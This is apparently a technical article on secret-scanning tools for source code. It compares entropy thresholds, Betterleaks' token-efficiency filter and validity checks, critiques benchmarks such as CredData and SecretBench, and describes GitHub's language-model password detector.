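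GitHub concluded that 90% of the alerts were not valid and advised others to check validity before raising an alarm. The advice is sensible, but GitHub's staff ruled out most of these alerts by looking at where they came from. About 18,000 came from only five repositories, full of test keys and dead credentials, and staff closed those in a few days. They then checked which of the remaining 2,000 or so still worked. GitHub develops a secret scanner and needs realistic fakes to test it, so other companies should not expect nine out of ten of their alerts to be harmless.

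GitHub's scanner now checks whether some provider-issued keys are still valid. For some of these, the alert also shows who owns the key, when it expires and which project it belongs to. GitHub offers no validity checks for passwords, private keys or connection strings. A password is difficult to check because the string does not show which account it opens, so a scanner would have to try it on one system after another, as an attacker does.

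### Does ranking by validity miss 46% of critical secrets?

GitGuardian warns companies with thousands of alerts against relying only on whether a key still works to decide which to deal with first. In a summary of its 2026 report, it states that this approach misses 46% of critical secrets, because no automatic check can confirm that they are valid. Passwork, which sells a password manager, names private keys, custom tokens and passwords as the main examples in *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026*.

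By GitGuardian's figure, validity checks would confirm 54 of a company's 100 critical secrets. A company that repairs only those will leave the other 46 alone, but one that repairs them first and then turns to the unconfirmed ones will get to all 100. GitHub's staff worked in roughly this way, and reviewed by hand what the checks could not settle. So the warning applies much more to companies that treat unconfirmed secrets as harmless than to those that use validity checks to decide which secrets to repair first.

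It is also uncertain how many of the 46 are dangerous. Somebody rated them critical without knowing whether they work, and some must be dead. If half are dead, the company has 54 + 23 = 77 working critical secrets, and validity checks miss 23 of them, or 30%. If 90% are dead, as among the alerts in GitHub's unusual repositories, the checks miss 4.6 of 58.6, or about 8%. The 46% is best read as the share of apparently critical secrets that GitGuardian could not check. The share of working critical secrets that a company would overlook is probably lower.

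Truffle Security's search supports the warning, though not the number. It found 51,067 working MongoDB connection strings, 9% of all the working secrets it found, and GitHub has no validity check for them. A company that sorted its alerts by GitHub's check alone would have ranked all of them below the confirmed keys. Truffle Security confirmed them by trying them, so the size of the gap depends partly on which checks a scanner's maker is willing to run. It makes sense to move an alert down the list when the check reports the secret as revoked, but not when there is no result.

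## Measuring randomness: the entropy threshold in Gitleaks and its replacement in Betterleaks

A password that someone made up has no prefix or checksum, so a scanner has to look for other signs. A password in code usually follows a name such as `password` or `secret`, and good passwords and keys look random. Gitleaks, a free scanner that programmer Zach Rice started about eight years ago, checks for both.

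The Debian operating system's copy of Gitleaks includes a small configuration file, *generic.toml*, which contains a version of the rule for generic secrets. A regular expression looks for a name that includes a word such as "key", "token" or "password", followed by an equals sign or something similar, and captures a value of 10 to 150 characters. Gitleaks then discards the value unless its Shannon entropy is above 3.5 bits per character. This entropy check is necessary because the regular expression also matches lines like `password = old_password`, which copy one variable to another and contain no secret.

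### Shannon's formula and its length limit

The entropy of a string is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the string's characters that are the *i*-th distinct character. In "password", the letter "s" fills two of the eight places and six other letters fill one each. Since −log₂ *p* equals log₂(1/*p*), the entropy is

2/8 × log₂ 4 + 6 × 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 bits.

Entropy depends only on how many times each character occurs, not on their order, so "drowssap" scores 2.75, the same as "password". The string "abcdefghijkl" scores 3.58, which is high enough for Gitleaks to treat it as random.

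A string with *k* distinct characters has the highest entropy when they are all equally common. Each then makes up 1/*k* of the string, and the formula gives *k* × 1/*k* × log₂ *k* = log₂ *k*. Since log₂ 11 is 3.46 and log₂ 12 is 3.58, a value needs at least 12 distinct characters to pass a threshold of 3.5. A password shorter than 12 characters therefore can't pass, even if every character was picked at random.

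Rice's example is the password "mcjrx4". Its six characters are all different, so it has the highest score possible for its length, log₂ 6 or 2.58 bits, but it still scores below "password". (Gitleaks would miss it anyway, because the regular expression captures only values of ten or more characters.) Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to accept "mcjrx4" also accepts the harmless `old_password`, which scores 3.08.

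A 12-character password passes the threshold only if no character repeats. If a program picks the characters at random from the 62 letters and digits, the chance of no repeats is about 32%. The threshold therefore rejects roughly two out of three such passwords, even though most people would consider them strong.

### Commit hashes and other harmless strings

Long strings pass the threshold much more easily, whether or not they are secret. A Git commit hash has 40 hexadecimal digits. It would score log₂ 16, or 4 bits, if all sixteen possible digits were equally common, but some come up more often than others, so a typical hash scores about 3.7. Gitleaks' generic rule examines a hash only if it follows a suspicious name, but programmers often store one under a name like `cache_key`.

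A random key of 16 hexadecimal digits, by contrast, scores only about 3.2 on average, because a string that short usually leaves out several of the 16 possible digits. Since entropy depends largely on length, the threshold tends to drop the key and flag the public hash, even though both consist of random hexadecimal digits.

Ordinary names can also be long enough to pass the entropy threshold. In the documentation of QDash, a quantum-computing project, *Credential Scanning* lists exceptions for names such as `x90_gate_fidelity`, which measures how accurately a quantum computer performs an operation. That name has 17 characters, 13 of them distinct, and scores 3.62. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) found that in the code websites send to browsers, entropy alone causes many false alarms from hashed file names, images stored as Base64 and deliberately scrambled libraries. But entropy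 is also more useful there, because developers usually compress this code by replacing names such as `password` with single letters, which leaves a scanner with only the value to examine.

### Separate thresholds for hexadecimal and Base64

Older scanners tried to account for the type of string. Early versions of TruffleHog examined strings of more than 20 characters and flagged hexadecimal strings that scored above 3 bits and Base64 strings that scored above 4.5. It needed two thresholds because a hexadecimal string cannot score above 4, while Base64, with its 64 characters, can reach 6.

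TruffleHog's Base64 threshold of 4.5 requires at least 23 distinct characters, so the tool examined Base64 strings of 21 or 22 characters but could never flag them. The hexadecimal threshold of 3 excludes almost no commit hashes, because practically all of them score well above it. Later versions of TruffleHog still have the `--entropy` option, but it has no effect, according to a copy of the manual on GitHub.

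The scanner *detect-secrets* uses the same two thresholds by default. When Yelp (2018) released it, the company acknowledged that the entropy check may miss "inherently bad passwords" and hoped that educating employees would make these rarer. Another detector in the scanner checks only the variable's name, not its value, so it can catch a weak password stored under `password`. It misses `login = "hunter2"` because "login" is not one of the names it looks for.

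Samsung's scanner CredSweeper also uses entropy minimums of 3 and 4.5 bits, but adjusts the minimum to the length of the string. It requires 3.8 bits for an 18-character string, for example. This is a sensible correction because it compares each string's entropy with that of a random string of the same length. CredSweeper still cannot distinguish a short random password from a short name with no repeated letters.

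### Byte-pair encoding and token efficiency

Rice's new scanner, Betterleaks, appeared on GitHub in February 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Betterleaks* (2026). He explained in *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks* that he no longer had full control of the Gitleaks name and code. By then he worked for Aikido Security, which sponsors Betterleaks. The new scanner accepts Gitleaks' settings, but its main filter looks for strings that are rare rather than random.

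The GitHub user DmitriyAlergant suggested the idea to Rice, who describes it in the blog post *Rare Not Random*. The idea relies on byte-pair encoding, a method of splitting text into model tokens. A program first splits a large collection of text into single bytes, one for each English letter. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, then repeats this many times, treating merged tokens as units. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later step may merge "th" and "e" into "the". To split a new string, the program applies the same merges in the same order.

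After about 100,000 merges, common words have tokens of their own. In `cl100k_base`, the set of tokens that Rice uses, "password", "github" and "function" are one token each. A random key contains few sequences that were common in the original text, so it breaks into many short tokens. Rice therefore defines

token efficiency = number of characters ÷ number of model tokens.

"Hello World" has 11 characters. Rice counts three tokens, which gives an efficiency of 3.7 characters per token. His list of the tokens shows only two, which would make it 5.5. His sample key, `ghp_xK7mP9qL2wR5nT3vJ8fY`, has 24 characters and 22 tokens, for an efficiency of 1.1. He chose a cutoff of 2.5 and treats anything below it as a likely secret.

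| String | Entropy (flagged above 3.5) | Token efficiency (flagged below 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hello World | 2.85 | 3.7 |
| mcjrx4 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| U@kkf8fo!! | 2.72 | 1.4 |
| A secret of 16 hexadecimal digits | 3.13 | 1.6 |
| The sample key | 4.58 | 1.1 |

Both measures flag the sample key. Token efficiency also flags the two short passwords and the hexadecimal secret, because dividing by the number of tokens largely removes the effect of length.

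Calculating it takes 11.75 microseconds per string, compared with 4.55 for entropy. Rice considers the difference negligible because scanners spend most of their time on regular expressions.

Token efficiency does not distinguish hexadecimal secrets from commit hashes. The hexadecimal secret in the table averages 1.6 characters per token, and a commit hash would average about the same, since both are strings of random hexadecimal digits. Each particular hash is also as rare as a key. A key is dangerous because a server accepts it, which can't be determined from its randomness or rarity.

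### The filter test on CredData

Rice tested both filters on Samsung's *CredData (Credential Dataset)*, a collection of code from 297 public repositories in which people labelled suspicious lines as real credentials or false alarms. He extracted every labelled value and checked whether each filter would keep it. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

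| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 21.1% | 70.4% | 0.325 |
| Token efficiency | 57.3% | 98.6% | 0.725 |
| Entropy and word filter | 76.6% | 67.1% | 0.715 |
| Token efficiency and word filter | 80.4% | 95.8% | 0.874 |

The entropy filter kept about 28,000 harmless strings, while token efficiency kept 7,894. In a later test on the same collection, Rice counted 43,603 harmless strings in all. If the filter test had about as many, entropy kept roughly 65% of the harmless strings and 70% of the secrets, which is not much better than choosing at random.

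The word filter drops a value that contains more than one occurrence of a word of four or more letters. It raises entropy's F1 from 0.325 to 0.715, about the same as token efficiency achieves without the filter. Much of token efficiency's advantage in precision therefore comes from recognising English words, which a plain word list can also do. Token efficiency still has higher recall when both use the word filter, keeping 95.8% of the secrets compared with 67.1% for entropy, though the length limit probably accounts for a good part of that difference.

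Some features of the test favour token efficiency. Rice picked its cutoff of 2.5 after looking at how the scores were distributed in CredData, but for entropy he used Gitleaks's existing cutoff of 3.5. A lower entropy cutoff would have raised recall but produced more false positives. A fairer comparison would have chosen the best cutoff for each measure on one half of the data and tested both on the other half.

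The harmless strings are not typical of code either. Samsung's team ran several existing scanners on the repositories and reviewed what they flagged, so many of the strings labelled harmless were included because a scanner had wrongly flagged them. Some of those scanners probably used entropy, and a string wrongly flagged by one entropy check is likely to be flagged by another. This makes entropy look worse than it would on ordinary code.

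A more serious problem is that CredData does not contain the original passwords, because publishing them would have leaked them again. Samsung replaced fixed-format keys with example keys, and other secrets with random strings of the same length and the same kinds of characters. A password like "summer7" might therefore appear in the data as "qkzvtb4". Token efficiency would probably miss "summer7", which is an English word and a digit, but catch "qkzvtb4". Even "mcjrx4" may be a replacement for something much easier to remember. The recall of 98.6% is therefore probably too high for passwords that people choose themselves, which are the ones generic rules are most needed for.

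### Why 98.6% is not the scanner's recall

In the launch post, Rice wrote that token efficiency "hits 98.6% recall compared to entropy's 70.4%" on CredData. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*, a news report from March 2026, repeated both numbers. Neither text explains that these numbers measure only the filter, so a reader could easily conclude that Betterleaks finds 98.6% of the secrets in a project.

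In the filter test, Rice used the labels in CredData to locate each secret, so the filter received all of them. A scanner has no labels and must first find each secret with a regular expression, so the filter never receives a secret that no expression matches. For example, Gitleaks' generic expression cannot match the password "U@kkf8fo!!" because it does not allow "@" or "!" in the value. Rice kept the expression narrow to avoid capturing too many email and web addresses, and he suggests that a better filter might allow a wider one.

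Expressions for provider-issued keys also miss some keys, which no filter can then recover. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) placed nine types of credentials in different positions in code. When a credential was an unquoted function argument, as in `connect(KEY)`, Gitleaks missed six of the nine types completely, including the keys for AWS, Google Cloud and Stripe. Its expressions for these keys require a quotation mark, space, semicolon or line end after the key, so a closing bracket there prevents a match. So does an "&" after a key in a web address, which is a common way for keys to leak.

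Rice also tested Betterleaks as a whole scanner, with the same adjusted rules and three different settings for the filter:

| Filter in the scanner | False positives | Missed secrets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1,041 | 3,876 | 89.1% | 68.7% | 0.776 |
| Token efficiency | 1,722 | 1,531 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 0.870 |
| Token efficiency and a low entropy threshold | 1,031 | 1,578 | 91.3% | 87.2% | 0.892 |

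The best version has a recall of about 87%, so it misses roughly one secret in eight. With a recall of 98.6%, it would miss one in seventy. It is still a large improvement on entropy alone, which misses almost one in three. The rules were the same each time, so the filter must have caused the difference.

Recall also depends heavily on which code is scanned. Gitleaks had a recall of only 24% when Samsung tested it on CredData in 2022, but 88% in a comparison of nine scanners on other repositories.

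Rice acknowledges several weaknesses in his benchmark. He could not get CredData's own scoring script to work, so he had the AI model Claude write another, which he published. He also removed duplicates from the data and adjusted some of Betterleaks' rules for the benchmark, though he says he tried not to tailor them to particular secrets. He thinks some of the labels are wrong and that F1 might be off by about 0.05 in either direction. An error of that size would not erase the gap between 0.892 and 0.776, especially as wrong labels would affect both versions. But Rice also compares his 0.892 with CredSweeper's score of roughly 0.85, and that difference is smaller than his margin of error.

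### Entropy inside Betterleaks

Betterleaks still uses entropy. In the whole-scanner test, adding a low entropy threshold to the generic rule removed 691 false positives and lost only 47 secrets. The threshold was 2.73 bits, which a string can reach only if it has at least seven distinct characters. The best-scoring version of the scanner would therefore reject "mcjrx4" (2.58 bits) and "U@kkf8fo!!" (2.72 bits), the two passwords that Rice uses to show what token efficiency can catch.

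Rice later moved these conditions into short expressions that users can edit. He writes in *Express YourCELf* that most filters for individual rules check both measures, and gives this example:

`entropy(finding["secret"]) <= 3.5 || failsTokenEfficiency(finding["secret"])`

The two vertical bars mean "or", so Betterleaks drops a value if either condition is true. With a threshold of 3.5, the old minimum of 12 distinct characters applies again. Betterleaks' *What's New*, the notes for version 1.2.0, has an example that uses "and" instead, with a threshold of 2.5. That expression drops a value only if it has low entropy and splits into long tokens, so Betterleaks would keep "mcjrx4". The "and" version has better recall but lower precision. Anyone relying on Betterleaks to find short passwords would need to check which version a rule uses.

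The token-efficiency test itself is more complicated than a single cutoff. According to the code in *Rare Not Random*, it works like this:

1. If the value is shorter than 20 characters, remove any line breaks.
2. If the value contains a listed word of five or more letters, drop it.
3. Set the cutoff at 2.5. For a value shorter than 12 characters that contains a listed word of three or more letters, lower the cutoff to 2.1.
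4. Drop the value if its token efficiency is at or above the cutoff.

The lower cutoff makes the test stricter for short values that contain a word, because they must break into more tokens to count as secrets.

### Weak passwords and other languages

Rice warns that token efficiency does badly with passwords like "password123" and "chibearsfan123", and with passphrases made of several ordinary words. These resemble natural language, so they split into a few long tokens. The filter's second step always drops "password123", because one word of five or more letters is enough to drop a value.

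The entropy filter also misses "password123", which scores 3.28 bits, below the threshold of 3.5. But it catches "chibearsfan123", which scores 3.66 because it has 14 characters and only one repeated letter. The new filter is therefore worse than the old one for some weak passwords. An attacker who finds a password in a public file can use it even if it is weak.

A reader of Rice's post asked how to find such passwords. The value alone is weak evidence, because "chibearsfan123" could also be a username. The variable's name and the surrounding code are better evidence. Rice plans to let Betterleaks send anonymised candidates to a language model, which could classify them from their context.

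Harmless text in languages other than English can cause false positives, because the tokens in `cl100k_base` come mostly from English text and words in other languages break into shorter pieces. The Polish word for luck, "szczęście", has nine letters and four tokens, so its efficiency is 2.25, on the same side of the cutoff as a secret. Entropy does not have this bias because it doesn't depend on a vocabulary, which is another reason to keep both measures.

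There seems to be no independent test of Betterleaks so far. AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, noted in November 2026 that the 98.6% comes from the author's own benchmark. Companies have adopted the scanner anyway. CodeRabbit, a code-review service, runs it on the changed files in pull requests and says it detects secrets better than Gitleaks, but gives no figures. Rice recommends telling coding agents to run it on any code they generate. For that use, the most valuable test would use passwords that people and models actually write, since results on CredData's random replacements are weak evidence of how well the scanner detects those.

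## Nine secret scanners compared on one set of repositories

SecretBench, a collection from North Carolina State University, keeps the original secrets, unlike CredData. Its makers therefore share it only with researchers and tool developers who sign a data protection agreement. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compares nine scanners on SecretBench. GitHub's 75% precision score comes from this study.

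The results describe the scanners of early 2023. The researchers used Gitleaks 8.2.7 and TruffleHog 3.18.0, and both tools have had many new versions since. The study is still the usual baseline, and its explanation of why scanners make errors is less outdated than its scores.

### Building SecretBench

To choose the code for *SecretBench*, Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) started with 761 regular expressions for known types of secrets, 751 of which they copied from TruffleHog. They searched Google's copy of the open-source code on GitHub and found at least one match in 2.2 million repositories. After dropping copies, inactive projects and projects with only one contributor, they had about 89,000 left. An algorithm then picked 818 of these so that each common pattern occurred in at least ten repositories and each rare one in at least two.

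The team used the expressions only to choose the repositories. It then searched them with TruffleHog and Gitleaks, two of the scanners that the later study compared, and found 97,479 candidate secrets. Two researchers independently judged each candidate using the surrounding code, settled their disagreements and labelled 15,084 as true secrets. Many of these are the same key in several files or commits. The nine-tool study reports 4,457 different true secrets, while the earlier paper reports 4,014, and neither explains the difference.

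For ethical reasons, the team did not test whether the secrets worked. Instead, it emailed developers about 200 of the labelled strings and received 56 replies. Developers fully agreed with the label in 44 replies, disagreed in six and were unsure in six. A "true" secret in SecretBench is therefore a string that looked real to two careful readers, and some of these secrets must have stopped working years earlier.

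### Matching alerts to secrets

Scanners print the same secret in different ways. For example, one includes some of the surrounding code, and another puts a thirty-line private key on a single line. Basak and colleagues therefore cleaned up the strings and accepted near matches. An alert counted as correct if it scored at least 0.7 on Jaro-Winkler similarity or at least 0.6 on Gestalt pattern matching when compared with a true secret from the same repository, and as false otherwise. Gestalt pattern matching finds the longest stretch that two strings share, then looks for more shared stretches on either side of it.

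The comparison measures recall in two ways. In the first count, a scanner had to report a secret in the right commit, file and line, and every copy counted separately. This is the count that matters to someone who has to remove every copy. In the second, the scanner only had to find the secret somewhere in the repository, and each different secret counted once. The second count is fairer for comparing tools because some of them do not report the commit or the line. GitHub's recall is 3% by the first count and 36% by the second.

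| Scanner | Precision | Recall (second count) | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 75% | 36% | 1,721 |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 45,932 |
| "Commercial X" | 25% | 48% | 86,607 |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 19% | 46% | 167,046 |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 90,982 |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% | 94,491 |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% | 181,310 |
| Whispers | 0.6% | 38% | 416,516 |
| SpectralOps | 0.3% | 67% | 1,547,994 |

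(The maker of "Commercial X" did not allow the researchers to name it.)

No scanner did well on both measures. SpectralOps had the second-highest recall, but only about one in 320 of its alerts was correct, even though the researchers used the mode the company recommended. At one minute per alert, a person would need almost 13 working years to check SpectralOps's alerts and about 29 hours to check GitHub's.

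The study's text gives GitHub's recall as 6%, which must be an error. The table shows that GitHub found 1,606 of 4,457 secrets, or 36%, and GitHub's F1 score of 0.48 is possible only with the higher figure. *DeepSecrets 2.0*, an article by the developer of another scanner, repeats the error, listing the 6% next to the 0.48.

TruffleHog's score depends mostly on whether it is set to report only secrets that it has confirmed with the issuing service. With this setting, its precision rose from 6% to 90%, and it reported 611 secrets instead of raising more than 90,000 alerts. About 550 of the 611 were correct, which is at most 12% of the secrets in SecretBench if each was a different secret. Many of the secrets it left out presumably no longer worked, so missing them matters less. But TruffleHog also drops a working secret if it cannot reach the service, and the confirmed results that were wrong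 included an example web address whose password was "password".

### Private keys and the matching rule

GitHub's recall may be overstated. The study reports that GitHub found 1,606 different secrets, but only 1,292 of its alerts were correct. If each alert reported one secret, GitHub found at most 1,292 secrets, and its recall was at most 29%.

The likely cause is the matching rule. Jaro similarity, the main part of the Jaro-Winkler measure, is

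(*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) ÷ 3

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two strings, *m* is the number of characters that have a partner in the other string no more than about half its length away, and *t* is half the number of partners that are out of order. This works well for names and short keys. But an RSA private key often has about 1,600 characters, so each of the roughly 60 possible characters occurs about 25 times. In two unrelated keys of that length, almost 90% of the characters will find a partner. Even if nearly all of them are out of order, *t* is only about half of *m*, and the similarity comes to (0.89 + 0.89 + 0.51) ÷ 3, or about 0.76. That is above the cutoff of 0.7, and Winkler's bonus for identical opening characters raises it further, since private keys tend to begin the same way. One correct alert for a private key could therefore count as finding every key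 of similar length in the repository.

The figures for private keys fit this explanation. GitHub found only 22 of the 5,789 copies in the right place but is credited with 914 of the 2,800 different keys. Whispers found 28 copies in the right place and is credited with 1,546 keys. Some of the gap must come from how the tools report locations, but probably not all of it. The researchers checked their matching by hand on 100 reported strings from each tool and found it correct for 97%. But most reported strings match nothing, so the matching rule can be right about them and still be wrong about long keys.

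Private keys make up 63% of the distinct secrets in SecretBench, so they largely determine the recall scores. Of the other secrets, Gitleaks finds 69%, SpectralOps 49%, GitHub 42% and TruffleHog 41%. Gitleaks still leads, but by a smaller margin, and GitHub catches up with TruffleHog while raising a fiftieth as many alerts.

### How much the scanners overlap

According to Basak and colleagues, TruffleHog reported 76% of the true secrets that ggshield reported, but Gitleaks reported only 18%. They conclude that developers should not rely on a single tool.

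The 18% cannot be right as a share of the secrets in the recall table. Gitleaks missed only 556 of those secrets, so it must have found at least 1,512 (73%) of the 2,068 that ggshield found. The researchers may have compared the strings as each tool printed them, which would count the same key in two formats as two secrets.

The scores for each type of secret are better evidence for using more than one tool. TruffleHog found 98% of the database and server addresses that contain credentials, while Gitleaks found 41%. Gitleaks found 85% of passwords and TruffleHog found 17%, though these scores are based on only 60 different passwords. The researchers recommend that teams choose tools based on the kinds of secrets their project uses.

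### Causes of false alarms

The researchers inspected 50 false positives from each tool. Many came from regular expressions that were too general. Whispers treated any text ending in "key" or "token" as a secret, so it reported "testkey" and "sampletoken". A similar expression for passwords matched "pwd", which is also the Unix command that shows the current folder. Some tools reported the opening line of a private key in a template that had no key after it.

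More specific expressions also produced false positives. The one for Stripe's payment keys matched `sk_live_` followed by a row of ones, a dummy key in the right format. To find GitLab tokens, TruffleHog searched for 20 to 22 suitable characters in a row with the word "gitlab" nearby. The prefix `glpat`, which would have identified a token, was optional in the expression, presumably so that it could also find older tokens. In a link to GitLab's manual that ended in `#add-a-file-using-the-command`, TruffleHog reported the 21 characters `add-a-file-using-the-` as a token.

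The study also attributes some errors to entropy checks. In its example, a random-looking secret of 47 characters supposedly scores 4.08 bits, less than the 4.11 bits of the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString". The order seems to be reversed, because Shannon's formula gives 4.12 for the secret and 4.09 for the phrase. Even so, no threshold could usefully separate two strings that are 0.03 bits apart. The example comes from a discussion on TruffleHog's GitHub page and may not describe the tested version, 3.18.0. The study turned on TruffleHog's entropy option, but that version may already have ignored it, as later versions do. Commit hashes, which other tools' entropy checks fail to filter out, are a more common problem. SecretBench's "Other" category consists largely of such hashes and random strings, and more than 99% of its 66,690 candidates are harmless.

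Most of these mistakes were already familiar. Saha, Denning and colleagues (2020), in *Secrets in Source Code*, scanned about 300 repositories and listed nine common kinds of false positive. Besides placeholders and test files, the list includes lines such as these:

`password = getPassword()`

`password = ui.password`

In both, the program gets the password from somewhere else when it runs. A scanner that learned to skip anything ending in brackets would miss real passwords that end that way. Saha and colleagues add that even a person cannot tell whether some strings are real secrets without trying them.

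### Causes of misses

Basak and colleagues also looked at 50 missed secrets from each tool and found three main causes.

- **Faulty expressions.** Whispers expected the word "key" or "token" at the end of the text, so it could miss a line like `api_key="xxxx"`, where the value comes after the word.
- **Skipped files.** Ggshield ignored HTML files, the source code of web pages, to avoid false positives. But HTML files contain 1,337 of the 15,084 true secrets in SecretBench, so this decision alone cost it almost 9% of them.
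- **Missing rules.** TruffleHog had no rule for the keys of IGDB, a database of video games. Nobody had updated the rules of Whispers since August 2021.

Missing rules and faulty regular expressions are easy to fix once someone notices them. But ggshield's makers chose to skip HTML, accepting lower recall in exchange for higher precision, so reversing that decision would bring back the false positives.

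### What SecretBench cannot measure

SecretBench contains only secrets that TruffleHog or Gitleaks flagged, and Basak and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results for those two tools. The effect is large. By the researchers' counts, the two scanners together found at least 95% of the true secrets, but their combined recall was bound to be close to 100% because a secret that both missed never became a candidate. The scanners' real recall, together or separately, must be lower than measured.

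The same gap lowers the other scanners' measured precision. If SpectralOps or GitHub found a real password that TruffleHog and Gitleaks had both missed, the study counted it as a false alarm. This can't explain SpectralOps's low precision, because an implausible number of its 1.5 million alerts would have to be real secrets that the other two missed. It could matter for GitHub, which had only 429 alerts counted as false. Many of them may be real keys, since GitHub looks mainly for formats that rarely occur by accident.

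A scanner's rank can depend on how its maker treats these unlabelled findings. *DeepSecrets 2.0* puts its scanner at the top of the nine-tool table with 93% recall and 69% precision. A scanner that finds 93% of SecretBench's true secrets and ignores 92% of its harmless strings, as the article reports, would produce about 14,000 true alerts and 6,600 false ones across all the candidates, a precision of 68%. The published 69% therefore seems to cover only strings that SecretBench labels. But the article's title also advertises "+10K Extra". If these are 10,000 further alerts, the rules of the nine-tool study would count them all as false, and the precision would drop to about 46%, the same as Gitleaks. Some of them are probably real secrets, but SecretBench has no labels to show how many.

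Secrets without a known format are also scarce in SecretBench. The team chose repositories by searching for known formats, then collected candidates with two tools that rely heavily on regular expressions. Passwords make up only 60 of the 4,457 different secrets, about 1%, which is surely less than their share of real leaks.

### Newer versions on other material

In *Argus* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tested Gitleaks 8.21.4 and other scanners on 97 suspicious strings, 57 of them real secrets. Gitleaks had a precision of 79% but a recall of only 46%. With so few secrets, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 60%, still far below the 88% of 2023. Gitleaks did not necessarily get worse, because the researchers took all 97 strings from a scan by TruffleHog, a competing scanner, and five of the ten types they chose were database or server addresses, which Gitleaks also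 detected poorly in the older study. SpectralOps did much better than in 2023, with a precision of 71% and a recall of 79%, but the test had only 40 harmless strings, so it could raise at most 40 false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also provide the best confirmation of the earlier finding that few TruffleHog alerts are genuine. They ran the tool on a large sample of repositories from GitHub and two similar sites, then had two people with security expertise judge each of 2,000 randomly chosen alerts. Fewer than 3.4% were genuine, compared with 6% in the 2023 study, which used different code and a different version of TruffleHog. Rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72% of all the alerts, and many of these were commit hashes or default settings.

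Results differ for text outside the code. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on issue reports, in which users describe bugs and often paste in logs or settings. TruffleHog had a precision of 55% and a recall of 94%, and Gitleaks had 49% and 90%. The high recall is not very surprising, because the researchers extracted their candidates with 761 regular expressions, apparently the set from SecretBench, nearly all of which come from TruffleHog. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limitation in its own data. In its balanced test of 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, a tool that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, so a precision near 50% can mean very little.

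TruffleHog had high precision but low recall in a test on one organisation's live websites. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala ran nine scanners, mostly different ones, on 194 credentials in the code those websites send to browsers. TruffleHog's precision was 90% and its recall 37%, even after Gorijala had added six rules for the credential types most common in the data. On a subset of 129 credentials, those rules had raised its recall from 7% to 50%. Even with them, it found none of the 54 subscription keys for Microsoft's Azure API Management service. Gorijala's own scanner did best, with a recall of 78%. All nine scanners missed the same 27 credentials (14%). *SecretSifter* (2026), a later paper on Gorijala's scanner, uses 198 credentials and reports the same 71 correct alerts and eight false ones for TruffleHog, so it provides little independent confirmation.

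| Material | Gitleaks: precision, recall | TruffleHog: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 818 repositories (2023) | 46%, 88% | 6%, 52% |
| 97 strings that TruffleHog had flagged | 79%, 46% | not scored |
| Issue reports | 49%, 90% | 55%, 94% |
| Code of live websites | not tested | 90%, 37% |

TruffleHog's precision ranges from 6% to 90%. The versions and settings differ between rows, but they cannot explain most of this variation. The tests also used different methods to choose the secrets and the harmless strings.

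*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* measured some of these effects directly, using made-up credentials of ten types. Of the credentials TruffleHog has rules for, it found 67% when each file contained only one and all of them when each file contained several. For example, it ignored the identifier of an AWS key on its own but always reported it when the secret half was also present. Most tests with one secret per file will therefore underestimate how well TruffleHog works on a real settings file.

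The same study compared Gitleaks, TruffleHog and a scanner written by its author, Shweta Mishra. Mishra's scanner had the most false positives on made-up harmless strings but the fewest on 292,527 lines of real code. It also had the highest recall, but Mishra declined to rank the tools. Each scanner found either all 40 samples of a credential type or none, so the 400 samples amounted to only ten independent observations. Mishra's scanner found every type that TruffleHog found and four more. If the two were equally good, all four differences would still favor the same scanner one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). More samples of the same types would not help. A company would learn more by testing scanners on its own code, with a few planted fakes of each type of secret it uses.

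## Language models as detectors of passwords and other secrets without a format

Most of the scanners in the SecretBench comparison judge a string by its own characters and a few words around it. A programmer who reviews an alert looks further. Suppose that the string `tiger-lake-42` turns up in four files:

| File | Line | What the string probably is |
|---|---|---|
| `config/production.yml` | `db_password: tiger-lake-42` | A working database password |
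| `docs/setup.md` | `DB_PASSWORD=tiger-lake-42 # change this` | A placeholder |
| `tests/test_login.py` | `login("ann", "tiger-lake-42")` | A made-up value for a test |
| `hikes/routes.py` | `route_id = "tiger-lake-42"` | The name of a hiking route |

A pattern that examines only the string must treat all four alike. A regular expression that also requires the word "password" nearby would flag the first two lines but would not show which password is in use. A language model can take into account the file's path, the variable names, the comments and how the program later uses the value. None of these clues is conclusive. Programmers sometimes test with a working password, and some people install software without changing the placeholder, which makes it the real password.

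### GitHub's password detector

GitHub released a detector of this kind in October 2024 because regular expressions raised too many false alarms on passwords. An engineering account from 2025, GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, and the current documentation, GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, describe roughly this procedure:

1. GitHub skips files in which it expects to find nothing useful, such as images.
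2. It sends a language model the location and contents of each remaining file, along with a description of what to look for and the format that the answer must have.
3. The model lists the strings that look like passwords. GitHub first used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo for this because it was cheap to run.
4. A second model may check the candidates. In GitHub's trials this was the larger GPT-4.
5. The system confirms that each reported string occurs in the file, since a language model can make one up.
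6. GitHub shows the remaining strings as alerts, in a separate list from provider-issued keys.

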